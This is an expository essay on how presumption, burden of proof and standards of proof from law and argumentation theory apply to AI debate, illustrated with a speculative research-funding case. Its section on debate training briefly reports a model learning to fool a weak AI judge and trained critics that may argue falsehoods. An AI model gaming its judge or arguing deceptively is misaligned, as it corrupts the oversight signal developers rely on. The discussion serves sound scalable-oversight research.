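# Burden of proof in AI debate over speculative claims

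## What do presumption and burden of proof mean in an AI debate?

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. Two models argue about a question, a judge picks the winner, and both models learn from the verdict. Burden of proof, a much older idea from law and the theory of argument, determines which side loses when the evidence leaves a question open. It matters in AI debate because training requires a verdict from every debate, so a judge who finds neither side convincing must still pick a winner. That choice depends on what the judge assumed before the debate.

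### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One agent's win is the other's loss, and the model plays against copies of itself to learn whatever raises its chance of winning.

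Irving and his co-authors give the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of each place's merits, only a single line of argument in which each agent has given its best reply. This method depends on the claim that, in such a game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat that claim as an empirical one that may not hold in every setting.

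"AI safety via debate" also draws an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. A judge with limited computing time who checks a single answer can handle the class of problems called NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If the same judge watches two perfect debaters, he can handle PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes. For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them, but Alice must also split her total into a count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of those counts is false too. Bob picks out a false one, Alice splits that half again, and after enough rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

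The paper's only machine experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two debating programs saw the whole image, committed to rival labels and took turns uncovering pixels. The judge was a classifier that saw only the uncovered pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. When one debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, the judge chose the true digit 88.9% of the time. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them, a condition that matters a good deal for claims about the future.

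### Which questions the method is for

People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. Debate is for harder tasks, where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to find alone.

Current work on debate training has the same target. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training a Google DeepMind model with a weaker model as judge. When the judge worked alone, the model learned to fool it. When a second player attacked each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and training recovered about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The experimenters used competition mathematics because they had correct answers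 to measure against. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, contrast such "crisp" tasks with "fuzzy" ones, such as good writing and open-ended research, where no program can check success and the reward has to come from somebody's judgement.

Choosing research directions is a task with few clear criteria for success. Much of the discussion concerns alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what their developers intend. *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) separates alignment research that experiments or formal methods can check from conceptual research, which is harder to evaluate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) imagines a debate-trained system that would help an AI company's developers with "prioritising and designing research directions".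 Three of its four co-authors sounded more doubtful a year later in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). That paper lists steering a body of research, including dividing resources between directions, among the important tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement goes systematically wrong. It argues that debate may not yet work for such tasks because it has no good way of adding up pieces of evidence that share the same assumptions.

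This use of debate is still hypothetical. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well AI agents judge early-stage research, cites a risk assessment by the evaluation group METR of agents inside four leading AI companies. METR found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

### Rival answers and single proposals

In the Alaska and Bali debate, two debaters defend rival answers and the judge decides which is better. In a different format, a proposer defends a single proposal, a critic attacks it, and the judge accepts or rejects it. Wells and colleagues (2026) train models this way in *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy*. They preferred this format because when two debaters each proposed a solution, they often arrived at essentially the same one, and then either agreed or argued over irrelevant details. Giving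 a critic the job of finding fault at least ensures that the two sides disagree.

Kenton and colleagues also use the proposer-critic format. The judge votes eight times on each debate, and if six votes favour the proposer, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore gains only when the judge votes against the proposal, whether or not the proposal is sound. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, since developers keep only the proposer's opening answer after training. In the original design, described in *AI safety via debate*, both agents instead choose what to argue for, and neither has to defend a falsehood.

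A critic in a debate can be free to agree with the proposer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version in which the critic reads the proposer's answer and decides whether to agree, and both debaters can win or lose. The paper describes this critic as closer to a verifier than an advocate. Because the critic could have agreed, the judge can infer more from its objection than from that of a critic who benefits from objecting every time.

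For the burden of proof, the two formats differ in whether the judge must endorse an answer. A judge choosing between rival answers always endorses one of them, while a judge who rejects a lone proposal endorses nothing and leaves things as they were. That makes rejection look like the natural default, though the format doesn't require it. A judge could equally well accept every proposal in which the critic finds no flaw.

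### Four terms from the courtroom

Lawyers have names for the rules that apply when there is doubt, and a case from Calegari and Sartor's *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) can illustrate all of them. A woman who shot and killed a robber in her house is on trial for murder and pleads self-defence.

The **presumption**, or default, is the verdict that stands if neither side persuades the judge. In a criminal trial, the presumption is acquittal, so the defendant would go free if neither she nor the prosecutor said anything.

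A party with the **burden of production** on a point must offer some evidence or argument, or lose the point without further discussion. Different parties can carry this burden on different points. If a woman charged with murdering a man pleads self-defence, the prosecution must produce evidence that she killed him and meant to, or the charge fails at once. She must produce some evidence of self-defence, such as her own testimony that he threatened her with a gun, or the court need not consider the plea.

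The **burden of persuasion** is the risk of losing if, after all the evidence is in, the judge is still not convinced to the required degree. Suppose the killing and the intent are beyond dispute, but the evidence about the gun conflicts. The defendant says the robber was threatening her, the prosecution says he was running away, and the court cannot tell which is true. The court acquits her because the prosecution carries the burden of persuasion on this point. The two burdens therefore fell on different parties, since the defendant had to raise self-defence and the prosecution had to defeat it.

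The **standard of proof**, or threshold, is how probable a claim must be before the judge accepts it. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court usually requires only that a claim be more likely true than false. A criminal judge who thinks it somewhat more likely than not that the robber was running away must still acquit.

Prakken and Sartor (2018), in *Burdens of proof and presumptions*, define the burden of persuasion by who loses if the evidence is balanced. Under a standard as high as the criminal one, the prosecution also loses when the evidence moderately favors it, so a demanding standard has some of the same effect as a burden. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* concedes that the line between rules about burden and rules about the required level of confidence is blurry. The distinction is still useful because rule-makers can change one without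 the other. For example, a court could keep the burden on the prosecution but require much less certainty.

Calegari and Sartor also built a formal model of the case that shows the effect of the burden of persuasion. The first pass labels each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided based on the arguments alone. Because the two accounts of the gun conflict and neither prevails, everything except the killing and the intent is undecided, including the murder charge. The second pass applies the burden of persuasion to the same evidence. The prosecution's undecided argument against self-defence is now rejected, so self-defence stands and the murder charge fails. Courts put this burden on the prosecution mainly because of the harm of convicting an innocent person, but the model would work equally well with the burden on the defendant, in which case she would lose.

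### Speculative claims

How often a judge needs rules about presumption and burden of proof depends on the kind of claim. If the debaters disagree about whether a software patch passes the tests, somebody can run the tests and settle the question in a few minutes, so it hardly matters who had the burden. If they disagree about whether a research programme will yield a usable alignment method within ten years, the judge has to give a verdict today, even though the evidence that would settle the question is up to ten years away.

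A speculative claim, in this sense, is one whose decisive evidence cannot arrive in time for the debate. Such a claim may be true or false, and a difficult claim is not necessarily speculative. A judge could not count the primes below an enormous bound, for example, but two debaters can narrow their dispute over the count to one number that the judge can test. Even skilful questioning cannot reduce a ten-year forecast to a fact the judge can test, because that fact does not exist yet. Irving and colleagues noted the general problem that two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. Their digit experiment did not have this problem, because there was always another pixel to uncover.

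The debaters can still point to the record of similar programmes, a weak step in the plan, or sometimes a small pilot. *rTaste* studies such pilots, which it calls minimum viable experiments, as inexpensive tests that indicate whether a direction deserves further investment. This evidence can shift a judge's view in either direction, but it seldom removes all doubt, and the judge has to count the remaining doubt against one of the debaters.

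For questions that are too hard, *AI safety via debate* recommends that the judge reward an agent who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Without the need to argue for it, an agent could plead ignorance about everything. This approach seems right for questions of fact, where "nobody can know this yet" may be the most honest answer. But when the debate is about a request for money, the money is either paid out or not, so a judge who answers "unknown" has in practice refused the request, unless some rule says that doubt counts in its favour.

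### A funding request

In an invented case, a proposer asks for 10 units of funding for an unproven research direction that returns 100 units if it works and nothing if it fails. A critic says that the judge should refuse. The judge votes to fund or refuse, and the vote serves as the reward for training both debaters.

Both sides accept the figures. This is a simplification, since people in real research disputes also disagree about what success would be worth. Buhl and colleagues similarly limit their imagined system to conceptual and empirical questions, excluding those that depend on value judgements. With the figures fixed, the debaters can disagree only about how likely the direction is to work, which nobody can find out before the vote. The proposer does not have to claim that it will work, only that it is worth 10 units to try. The probability of success needed to support that claim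 can be calculated from the two figures, but the actual probability cannot.

In the murder trial, the law supplies the presumption, the burdens and the standard, but the description of the case here supplies none of them. Unless someone writes them into the judge's instructions, the judge, whether a person or a language model, will fill them in from habit. Suppose the critic says only, "Nobody has shown that this works," and this is true. If the judge presumes that the proposal should be refused, that remark may be enough, and the proposer has to produce evidence or lose. If the judge presumes that it should be funded, the remark doesn't count against the proposal, and the critic has to produce evidence.

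## How does the judge's default decide who must supply evidence?

Suppose the critic in the funding case says only "Nobody has shown that this works", and the judge refuses the 10 units. The judge may think the research direction has almost no chance, or may give it a fair chance but fund only projects that will probably succeed. The judge may also consider the case exactly balanced and have a policy of refusing such cases. Each reason could look like a default against the proposal to someone who sees only the refusal, but the proposer would need a different argument to overcome each.

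### Prior, threshold and tie rule

The judge's prior is the probability the judge gives the claim before anyone speaks. The threshold is the standard of proof, and the tie rule decides the outcome when the judge's probability exactly equals the threshold.

The judge's prior is a belief about the research, while the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaye (1987), in *Apples and Oranges*, an article on statistical evidence in court, calls the judge's probability "personal" because people with different experience reach different figures from the same evidence. Two judges can therefore reasonably disagree about whether a research direction has a 10% or a 30% chance of success, but they should use the same threshold if they are spending the same money for the same possible benefit. Whoever designs a debate can therefore write the threshold into the judge's instructions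 without knowing anything about the proposals.

The tie rule hardly matters to a judge who thinks in exact probabilities, because such a judge almost never assigns a claim a probability exactly at the threshold. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, stipulates in a footnote that the court should acquit in a tie. Ties become common when a judge uses coarse categories. A judge who sorts claims into "shown", "refuted" and "unsettled" will put most speculative claims in the last group, so the tie rule will decide most verdicts.

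### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

Suppose the judge thinks a claim is true with probability p. Accepting it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss from accepting is (1 − p) × the loss from wrong acceptance. Rejecting it is a mistake with probability p, so the expected loss from rejecting is p × the loss from wrong rejection. The judge does better by accepting whenever the second figure is larger than the first, which happens when p is greater than

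t = loss from wrong acceptance / (loss from wrong acceptance + loss from wrong rejection).

The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to criminal trials in 1968. As Koppl (2018) restates it, a court should convict only if the expected harm of acquitting exceeds the expected benefit. Günther uses the same formula to calculate the threshold t for a criminal conviction. If convicting an innocent person of murder is ten times as bad as acquitting a murderer, t is 10/11, or about 0.91. For a theft with a much lighter sentence, his illustrative figures give about 0.57.

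A "loss" here is the difference in payoff between the right verdict and the wrong one in the same circumstances. In the funding case, wrongly accepting the claim loses the 10 units spent, and wrongly rejecting it forgoes a net gain of 90. The threshold is therefore 10 / (10 + 90), or 0.10.

Suppose the judge's prior is 0.2 and neither debater changes it. Funding brings a 0.2 chance of gaining 90 units and a 0.8 chance of losing 10, which is worth 18 − 8 = +10 units on average. Refusing is worth nothing, so the judge should fund. A judge who uses a threshold of 0.5 would refuse. Over a hundred such proposals, that judge would give up a net gain of about 1,000 units, even though about 80 of the refusals would be correct. Developers who score a judge by its percentage of correct verdicts treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so they are choosing a threshold of 0.5, even if they don't intend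 to.

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, suspects that much of the appeal of a 50% threshold in civil law comes from its being an obvious number, since the only others that stand out are 0% and 100%. He compares courts with doctors, who wouldn't choose chemotherapy or surgery by asking only whether the patient is more likely than not to have the disease. A sensible doctor also considers how much the treatment would help a patient who has it and harm one who doesn't.

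Günther thinks thresholds below one half are a serious problem in criminal law, because a judge would then convict people who are probably innocent. He rules them out because a wrongful conviction imposes an undeserved punishment, while a wrongful acquittal punishes no one. I don't have to accept that asymmetry for grants, since a failed project wastes money without punishing anybody.

Part of the discomfort comes from how the question is worded. A judge who is instructed to answer "Will this work?" and puts the probability at 0.2 naturally answers no. The same judge should answer yes if the question is "Is this worth 10 units to try?"

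A critic may do better to dispute the costs than the odds of success. Suppose the 10 units could go to a safe project with a sure net gain of 20. Funding a direction that fails now loses 30 (the 10 spent and the 20 forgone), and refusing one that works forgoes only 70. The threshold rises to 0.30, so a judge with a prior of 0.2 is right to refuse.

The formula also treats each case in isolation. Kaplow points out that his medical comparison is weaker because legal rules affect what people do before they reach a court. A debate judge's verdicts can have a similar effect when they serve as rewards. A threshold of 0.10 may suit the proposals the judge sees today, but over many rounds of training it could reward a proposer for submitting weaker ones, until a prior of 0.2 is too high.

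### How much evidence, and from whom

The prior and the threshold determine which debater must supply evidence and how strong it must be. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 0.2 is odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. By Bayes's theorem, the judge's new odds are the old odds multiplied by that ratio.

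At a threshold of 0.5, the proposer needs odds of 1. If the odds start at 0.25, reaching 1 requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 4, such as a pilot result that is four times as likely when the direction works as when it doesn't. Without such evidence, the proposer loses even if the critic says nothing.

At a threshold of 0.10, the proposer needs odds of only 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, and already has 0.25. To bring the odds below the threshold, the critic must now supply evidence with a ratio below about 0.44, which means it is at least 2.25 times as probable if the direction fails as if it works. The burden has moved from the proposer to the critic, although the judge's belief about the research is the same in both cases.

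The table gives the likelihood ratio at which the verdict changes, for several priors and thresholds. The proposer must supply evidence if this ratio is above 1, and the critic must if it is below 1. If it is exactly 1, the tie rule decides.

| Judge's prior | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 19 | 190 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| 0.20 | 0.44 | 4 | 40 |
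| 0.50 | 0.11 | 1 | 10 |

A small disagreement about the prior can reverse the outcome. Günther gives a criminal case in which the threshold for conviction is 0.9. The same evidence brings a judge with a prior of 0.13 to 0.91, which is enough to convict, but brings a judge with a prior of 0.12 only to 0.84. He doubts that statistics about similar cases can settle the disagreement, because a judge can usually choose among several groups of similar cases, each with a different figure. Research has the same problem, since a new alignment method could be grouped with all alignment proposals, all proposals from the same team, or all methods that rely on the same assumption, and the success rates of these groups could differ a great deal.

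Günther fixes the prior by rule, reading the presumption of innocence as an instruction to start from a probability of guilt of 1 − t, where t is the threshold for conviction. With a threshold of 0.9, the court starts at 0.1, and the prosecution needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81. If the court started from even odds, a ratio of 9 would be enough. The presumption thus makes conviction harder through both a low prior and a high threshold. Günther intends this combined effect to protect defendants, but in a debate it could happen by accident. A judge told to "be sceptical" might lower the prior from 0.2 to 0.1 and also raise the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. The proposer, who had needed no evidence, would then need a likelihood ratio of 9.

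These figures describe the position before anyone has spoken, and it can change during the debate. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the proposer produces a pilot result with a ratio of 6. The odds rise to 1.5, a probability of 0.6, and the critic will now lose unless he finds evidence with a ratio below two thirds. *A formal model of legal proofs standard and burdens* (2010) calls this shifting need for evidence the tactical burden. It depends on how likely an advocate thinks he is to lose if he adds nothing more. The burden of persuasion, which the law assigns, stays on the same party throughout.

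### What a judge can infer from silence

A judge should often change its belief when a debater offers nothing, contrary to what we have assumed so far, because debaters choose what to show. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, imagine someone who knows how ten voters will vote and mentions three who support candidate A. This suggests that A is ahead if the speaker is a friend making conversation, but it is weak evidence if the speaker is trying to persuade you that A will win, since almost any candidate has three supporters to mention. The listener then has to consider the seven voters the speaker left out.

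Economists have taken this reasoning to its limit in the unravelling argument. Suppose everybody knows that the proposer has run a pilot, and that each score from 1 to 5 was equally likely. The proposer can show the score or withhold it, but cannot fake it. If the judge treats a missing score as an average one, a 3, then proposers with a 4 or a 5 will show theirs. A missing score must then be a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a proposer with a 3 gains by showing it. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a proposer with a 2 will show it too. Only the worst score stays hidden, so the judge can treat a missing score as a 1.

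*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) questions the common view that competition between advocates brings out the facts. A sophisticated judge who knows enough about the issues and the parties' aims may not need competition, because a single interested party will reveal everything. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed judge, competition is generally not enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2007) explains that opposition helps because, when both sides can see all the evidence and present it easily, whichever side a piece of evidence favours will produce it.

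AI debaters have opposed interests by design. If both can also see the same pilot, it matters little which of them carries the burden. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* demonstrates this with a lawsuit in which both parties have a perfectly reliable videotape. If they expect the court to rule for the plaintiff when nobody shows the tape, the defendant will show it whenever it clears him. A court that sees no tape can therefore conclude that he was at fault, whether its threshold of proof is 1% or 99%. If they expect the opposite ruling, the plaintiff will show the tape whenever it helps her, so its absence clears the defendant. Both defaults are self-confirming and lead to the correct verdict, and they differ only in which party has to produce the tape.

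The choice of default matters once the parties have unequal access to evidence. Demougin and Fluet describe a patient who sues a doctor with only limited evidence of negligence. If the court presumes against the doctor on that evidence, a careful doctor will usually produce records, so a doctor who produces none was probably careless. If the court presumes in the doctor's favour, even a careful doctor has no reason to produce records, so the court can't infer anything from their absence. The patient then has no case and doesn't sue. Each practice is consistent with how people behave under it, but the first may give doctors a better reason to take care. Demougin and Fluet conclude that a burden-of-proof rule is useful for steering courts and parties towards the better practice. They also show that a more active judge could do without the rule by announcing during the case how he will decide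 if no more evidence arrives.

### Giving the two sides different tasks

A judge may not have time to hear everything the debaters know. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, ask what rules such a judge should adopt. In their model, five facts bear on a decision, each favouring one side or the other, and the correct verdict goes to the side with at least three. Both debaters know all five facts and neither can lie, but the judge can hear only two facts in total. The judge wants rules that lead to the wrong verdict in as few of the 32 possible combinations as possible.

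If a single debater speaks and wins by citing any two favourable facts, the judge errs in 10 combinations. Insisting that the two facts come from particular groups cuts the errors to 4. Letting both debaters speak at once, with one fact each, gives at least 5 errors. Letting one speak and the other reply brings the minimum down to 3, but only under a rule that looks unfair. In the best rule found, a debater who cites fact 1 can be answered only with fact 2, and one who cites fact 3 only with fact 4. Requiring a specific answer lets the judge learn about two facts from one remark. If the opponent answers fact 1 with fact 5, the judge ignores fact 5 and infers that fact 2, like fact 1, goes against the opponent.

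Ordinary listeners seem to reason somewhat like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine debating whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. Their opponent had cited a decline in Amsterdam, and the students could reply with an improvement in just one other city. Of 62 students, 78% thought Brussels would be most persuasive, although an improvement in Manila, Cairo or Mexico City would have counted just as much towards "most capitals".

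A judge can reach the correct verdict every time by letting one debater make claims without proof and requiring the other to disprove them. The first debater names three facts that he says are in his favour, and his opponent wins only by proving that one of them is not. If all three claims are true, the opponent cannot disprove any of them and loses. If fewer than three facts favour the first debater, at least one claim is false and the opponent can prove it. The judge has to check at most one fact. This closely resembles the proposer-critic format, with the burden of production entirely on the critic.

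Accepting a proposal unless the critic disproves one of its claims relies on the critic knowing all the facts and being able to prove any of them. Suppose one of the proposer's three claims is that the method will still work on AI systems far more capable than today's. If that is false, the critic can't prove it now, and a bad proposal wins. If the proposer instead had to prove all three claims, a good proposal would lose because the proposer couldn't prove this one now either. Changing who bears the burden of proof can't produce evidence that neither debater has.

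In the other setting where Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 paper tests such rules, a speaker wants to show that his average performance on two tasks was above the population's, but he can present only one result. A listener who accepts any result in the top half will be wrong a quarter of the time. Requiring a result in the top third reduces that to a sixth, the lowest error possible. The listener has to ask for more than an average performance because the speaker picks his better result. A judge who lets a proposer choose which pilot to present has the same reason to demand a stronger result than if the pilot were chosen at random.

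### When the judge does not know what evidence exists

The unravelling argument assumed everybody knew the proposer had run a pilot. If the proposer may never have run one, silence is ambiguous. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) studied an arbitrator who must decide how much one party owes another. Each party may or may not have learned whether the true sum is above or below various amounts. Neither can present false information, but the arbitrator cannot verify how much either knows. Shin found that the unravelling argument then "has no force". In the outcome he describes, each side reports only its good news, and a party with bad news can pass for one with no news.

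The arbitrator can still draw conclusions from missing evidence, provided the rule for doing so reflects how well informed each party is likely to be. Shin's later paper, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), compared hearing two opposed parties with having the arbitrator investigate alone. Hearing the parties was strictly better, even when the arbitrator was on average as well informed as they were, because only that procedure allowed the arbitrator to allocate the burden of proof effectively.

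*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) gives a formula for what the judge should believe after a party stays silent. If the party had no evidence, the judge should keep the prior. If the party had evidence and hid it, the judge should adopt the belief that the hidden evidence would on average have justified. The formula averages these two beliefs, weighting each by the probability of its explanation given the silence. The more likely a party is to have evidence, the more its silence counts against it. Full unravelling occurs only when the party certainly has evidence and showing it costs nothing.

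Adding an opponent doesn't always solve the problem. Kartik and colleagues find that when disclosing evidence uses up resources, each party tends to disclose less as the other discloses more. A proposer with a moderately good result knows that the judge will think too badly of the proposal if he withholds it. But he also expects the critic's evidence to move the judge, on average, towards what he himself believes, so he has less reason to disclose the result. In some cases the judge ends up worse off than with one party alone, even though the two want opposite verdicts. If hiding evidence is penalised instead, for instance by fines, each party discloses more as the other does. A debater with only a few short turns is in something like the first situation, since every result he describes takes up space he could have used for another argument.

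A further complication is that AI debaters rarely fall silent. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* suggests that people read meaning into silence because they see a conflict between what a speaker would like them to believe and a constraint such as the need to be accurate. The speaker stays quiet because what he would like to say isn't true. A debater without that constraint will say it anyway, so the silence that matters to a judge is usually the lack of anything checkable in a long, fluent speech.

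### Two claims with the same prior

How far missing evidence should lower the judge's confidence in a claim depends on how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose a proposal makes a claim that a short pilot could largely settle, and the judge gives it a prior probability of 0.2. If the claim is true, the proposer will have favourable evidence to show with probability 0.8. If it is false, misleadingly favourable evidence will turn up with probability 0.05. The probability that the proposer shows no evidence is therefore 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 0.21. If the proposer shows none, the odds that the claim is true fall from 0.25 to about 0.05, and the probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.05.

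The second proposal makes a speculative claim about a method for AI systems that nobody has built yet. Even if the claim is true, the probability that favourable evidence will appear before the verdict is only 0.05. If the claim is false, it is 0.01. If no such evidence appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96, and the judge's belief falls from 0.2 to about 0.19.

At the threshold of 0.10 that fits the funding case, the judge should refuse the first proposal and fund the second, although neither proposer produced any evidence. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge refuses both. The missing evidence discredits the first proposal but barely affects the second, which the judge refuses because its probability was below 0.5 from the start.

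Favourable evidence would raise the probability of the checkable claim to 0.8 and that of the speculative one to about 0.56, so either would pass a threshold of 0.5. But such evidence appears for 80% of true checkable claims and only 5% of true speculative ones. A judge with this threshold would therefore reject 19 out of 20 speculative directions that would have worked.

Many real claims fall between these two. Suppose the first proposer had only an even chance of being able to run the pilot, and the judge doesn't know whether it took place. The formula from Kartik and colleagues then gives a belief of about 0.13 after silence, still enough for funding at a threshold of 0.10. The judge should refuse only if the chance that the proposer has a result is above roughly 71%. If the critic would also have seen any pilot and could freely show a bad result, silence from both sides means there was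 no pilot, and the judge should stay at 0.2. The judge's decision can therefore depend as much on whether the debaters have access to the same files as on what they say.

A critic's silence is informative in the same way. Suppose a critic has a 0.8 probability of finding a convincing flaw in a direction that will fail, and a 0.05 probability of finding one in a direction that will work. If the critic finds nothing, the judge's belief that the direction will work rises from 0.2 to about 0.54, enough to pass even a threshold of 0.5. For a speculative claim whose flaws nobody can detect yet, the two probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.01, and the critic's silence would barely raise the judge's belief, from 0.2 to about 0.21.

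### When "no evidence was offered" is a reason to reject

Logicians have traditionally treated arguing from missing evidence as a fallacy, but Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, regard many such arguments as merely weak. The two proposals suggest that missing evidence counts against a claim to the extent that the evidence would have been more likely to appear if the claim were true, provided that the proposer could have obtained it and had room to present it.

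Kaye applies much the same test to a well-known puzzle about a woman run down by a bus. Her only proof against the Blue Bus Company is that it runs 80% of the buses in town. That figure is well above one half, yet many lawyers think she should lose. Kaye's explanation is that she could easily have obtained better evidence, so its absence counts against her. If nothing better had been available, he is not at all sure she should lose. A proposer whose only evidence is that one in five similar research programmes succeeded is in a comparable position. If a week's work would have produced a pilot, the judge should ask why there isn't one. But if no pilot could test the claim, the success rate of similar programmes may be the best evidence anyone has, and the judge should use it.

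A judge may still be right to reject a claim even when the lack of evidence doesn't make the claim less likely. If the prior is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.10, an unsupported proposal loses because it started below the threshold. Tuzet, writing on legal argument, distinguishes using missing evidence to infer what is plausibly true from using it to trigger a rule about what the court should take as true. The second use needs its own justification, which in the funding case would have to come from the prior and from how bad each kind of error would be.

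The critic's remark that nobody has shown the direction to work is therefore an incomplete argument. For it to count as evidence, the critic has to add that somebody would probably have shown this by now if the direction worked. That may well be true of a method that a dozen groups have tested for ten years, but it is unlikely to be true of one proposed last month.

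## Where do law and argumentation theory put the burden, and why?

A judge who can put numbers on a claim's prior probability and on how bad each kind of error would be can calculate which debater must supply evidence. Courts seldom have these numbers, so they use rules of thumb about which party should lose a close case. Philosophers of argument have adopted some of these rules and disputed others.

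Who bears the burden of proof can decide a case by itself. Brian Schaffer, a boy in Maryland with learning disabilities, needed a new school in 1997. His parents thought the public school system's plan for him was inadequate, so they sent him to a private school and asked the system to pay. An administrative law judge put the burden of persuasion on the parents and ruled against them. After a federal court held that the burden belonged to the schools, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents.

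### Asserting a claim and asking for change

The Court started from the ordinary rule that plaintiffs bear the risk of failing to prove their claims. It quoted a treatise's explanation that the plaintiff "generally seeks to change the present state of affairs". A second reason is the legal maxim "He who asserts must prove", which the philosopher Douglas Walton discusses in *Burden of Proof* (1988). In court, both reasons usually put the burden on the same party, because whoever sues is both making a claim and asking for a change.

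The rule that whoever asserts something must prove it can conflict with the rule that whoever challenges an existing belief must give reasons against it. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) quotes a dialogue by the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley in which Hylas can give no good reason for believing in matter, but says he will go on believing in it until somebody gives him good reasons to stop. His opponent answers that whoever affirms something should prove it. Hylas is asserting a belief he already held, so he loses under the first rule but wins under the second.

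Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century English churchman, wrote the classic account of the presumption for what already exists. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2013) quotes his definition of a presumption as a position that "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against it", which is different from an estimate of probability. Whately granted this presumption to prevailing opinions and existing institutions, including the Church. He also advised speakers against offering weak arguments of their own when they could simply insist on their opponent's burden. In Walton's retelling, a speaker who makes this mistake is like an army that leaves a fort it could have held and loses in the open field.

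Whately's rule would protect any existing institution. A defender could argue that change is disruptive and that an arrangement that has lasted has passed some tests, but these arguments about disruption and probability carry little weight when the status quo is an unspent sum of money.

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) discusses an example from the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore that is nearly the same as the funding case. A wants M to invest in his property, and B wants M not to. If M stays in doubt, M keeps the money, so B gets what he wants even if he says nothing. Wigmore calls A's burden the risk of nonpersuasion. B also takes some risk by staying silent, since he can't tell how weak an argument would be enough to persuade M.

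A has this burden because an investor who does nothing doesn't invest, not because a rule assigned it. A debate judge, however, has to return a verdict, and "refuse" takes no less effort than "fund", so somebody has to decide which of the two counts as doing nothing.

How much a party must prove also depends on what it asserted. Walton came to think that there is no burden of proof when a group deliberates about what to do. Godden and Wells (2022), in *Burdens of Proposing*, disagree. They argue that somebody who merely raises an option for consideration must show, if challenged, that the group could take it, while somebody who recommends the option must show that the group should. A request for 10 units is a recommendation in this sense, but it recommends only an attempt.

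### Access, cost and plausibility

Brian Schaffer's parents argued that the schools should carry the burden of proof because they had the relevant information. The U.S. Supreme Court called this their most plausible argument, since litigants don't ordinarily have to prove facts that only their opponents know. But it declined to move the burden because the law already gave parents access to the evidence, by letting them see the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation of their child.

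Access to information alone doesn't explain who carries the burden in other settings. Dare and Kingsbury compare income tax with used-car sales. Taxpayers keep the records, so they must prove their income, and the tax collector's figure stands if they can't. A car's seller also knows more than the buyer, but by tradition the buyer has to find the faults, because the buyer has a motive to look for them and the seller has a motive to hide them. Both rules can be sensible ways of getting the facts out.

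The burden can also depend on how bad a mistake would be. In another of Dare and Kingsbury's examples, a handyman's ladder is too short to reach the gutters and the householder offers his own. They say the householder should show that it is safe because a fall is so much worse than a dirty gutter, not because he asserted that it is safe. Aijaz and colleagues analyse such cases by expected utility, an approach similar to the cost-based threshold. They contrast the ladder with a fork in the road, where a driver who is late for an appointment loses as much by wrongly going left as by wrongly going right, so neither direction needs more evidence than the other.

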